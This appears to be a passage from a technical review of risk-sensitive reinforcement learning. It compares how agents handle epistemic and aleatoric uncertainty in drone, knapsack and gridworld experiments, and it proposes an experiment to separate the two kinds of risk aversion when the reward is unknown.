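The experiment used nine possible policies, 6,000 episodes and up to 20 reversed comparisons. With known transition probabilities, the weighted version's total regret averaged between 2,603 and 2,700 across four kinds of attack, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for a version that gave every comparison equal weight. With unknown transition probabilities, the figures were 3,559 to 3,630 and 5,943 to 6,026. Both versions were optimistic about the reward, so the gain came from the weighting. A third version, which didn't allow for reversed comparisons and so had a smaller confidence set, sometimes had even lower regret. A smaller set leaves less room for optimism, so the experiment doesn't show that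 optimism beats a neutral or cautious attitude to the reward.

Optimism about the reward makes sense only if the agent will get feedback and can survive being wrong. It would be a poor rule for a deployed robot that encounters lava and cannot ask for guidance.

Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis (2023), in *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Exploration*, combine epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Their agent learns a return distribution whose parameters reflect its beliefs, then chooses the action with the highest mean minus variance. Over ten runs on two Atari games and a highway simulator, it beat one method based on epistemic uncertainty, one based on aleatoric uncertainty and one that added the two. The epistemic method did especially badly in the highway simulator, which Malekzadeh and colleagues think is because it ignores aleatoric uncertainty.

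That result fits the idea that an exploring agent should still avoid aleatoric risk, but the methods also used different networks and learning rules. The new agent's action rule has no bonus for epistemic uncertainty, so the test doesn't show the value of seeking it out. UA-DQN comes closer to treating the two uncertainties in opposite ways, because its rule penalises aleatoric uncertainty and explores where its networks disagree.

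### Changing the attitude during training

Wu and colleagues' agent adjusts its risk aversion as it learns. It trains several networks, takes the mean of each network's return distribution, and applies CVaR across those means, which makes it risk-neutral toward aleatoric uncertainty. For each state and action, it chooses a CVaR level α between 0.1 and 1 so that the risk-adjusted value changes as little as possible over time.

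The drone test had to reach a target among obstacles. The table shows success and collision rates at three obstacle densities, in percent, over 500 test flights:

| Agent | Success at 2, 6 and 12 | Collisions at 2, 6 and 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 88, 74, 52 | 4, 10, 25 |
| CVaR over chance, α = 0.5 | 88, 70, 48 | 5, 15, 32 |
| TOP, which adjusts its optimism | 90, 78, 60 | 1, 5, 26 |
| DRL-ORA | 92, 81, 64 | 6, 13, 28 |

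DRL-ORA reached the target most often of these four agents, but it collided more often than the neutral agent at every density. Its advantage came from having fewer flights that neither reached the target nor collided. TOP collided less often than DRL-ORA and reached the target nearly as often, so it may be the better choice where avoiding collisions is a priority.

The knapsack problem gives a cleaner result. Fixing α at 1 in DRL-ORA made the algorithm neutral about disagreement between its networks and changed nothing else. This version performed worse early in training, so the adaptive epistemic setting helped at that stage.

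Researchers disagree about whether an agent should start out cautious. In the drone and knapsack tests, DRL-ORA began with little caution and became more cautious when its networks' outputs differed widely. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* recommends the reverse. Its adaptive agent starts cautiously, with a low quantile across models, and later moves to a high one, especially for actions it has seldom tried.

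That agent beat posterior sampling in RiverSwim, where it needed to explore, and in a Frozen Lake task with a tempting shortcut that usually led to a hole. In Frozen Lake, agents with a fixed quantile of 0.3 generally had less regret than those with 0.5, but 0.1 could be worse than 0.3. The best order probably depends on whether early mistakes do little harm, as in a simulator, or are hard to undo.

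### An experiment that would separate the two

No published experiment seems to vary epistemic and aleatoric risk aversion separately when the reward is unknown. PG-BROIL produces the data needed to do this, because it scores each episode under every reward hypothesis. A researcher could average the worst fraction α_A of episode scores under each hypothesis, then average the worst fraction α_E of those averages across hypotheses. The learner, posterior and number of episodes could stay the same for every choice of α_A and α_E.

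A suitable task would give a robot three routes to a target: a plain road, a slippery shortcut with known odds, and a dry shortcut over terrain that the demonstrations never showed. Both shortcuts should have the same mean return, slightly above the road's. The theory predicts the following choices:

| α_A | α_E | Predicted route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Either shortcut |
| 0.1 | 1 | Dry shortcut |
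| 1 | 0.1 | Slippery shortcut |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Plain road |

A fifth agent should average the reward functions and then apply CVaR over chance, as many chance-averse agents would. Scoring each route relative to the road would prevent a constant in the rewards from determining which hypotheses count as bad. With at least 100 hypotheses, the worst tenth would contain ten or more.

The researchers would choose a true reward for each trial and hide it from the agents. They would draw some of these rewards from the posterior and give others a penalty that no hypothesis includes. They would fix α in advance and report the true mean return, the CVaR over episodes, and the mean return in the worst tenth of true rewards. In the trials with the extra penalty, neither epistemic nor aleatoric risk aversion should reliably help.

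Finally, they would repeat the test with ten times as many demonstrations. If the new demonstrations cover the unfamiliar terrain and show that it is safe, the agent with α_E = 0.1 and α_A = 1 should start using the dry shortcut too. If the new demonstrations show only more driving on the road, the agent's choice shouldn't change.
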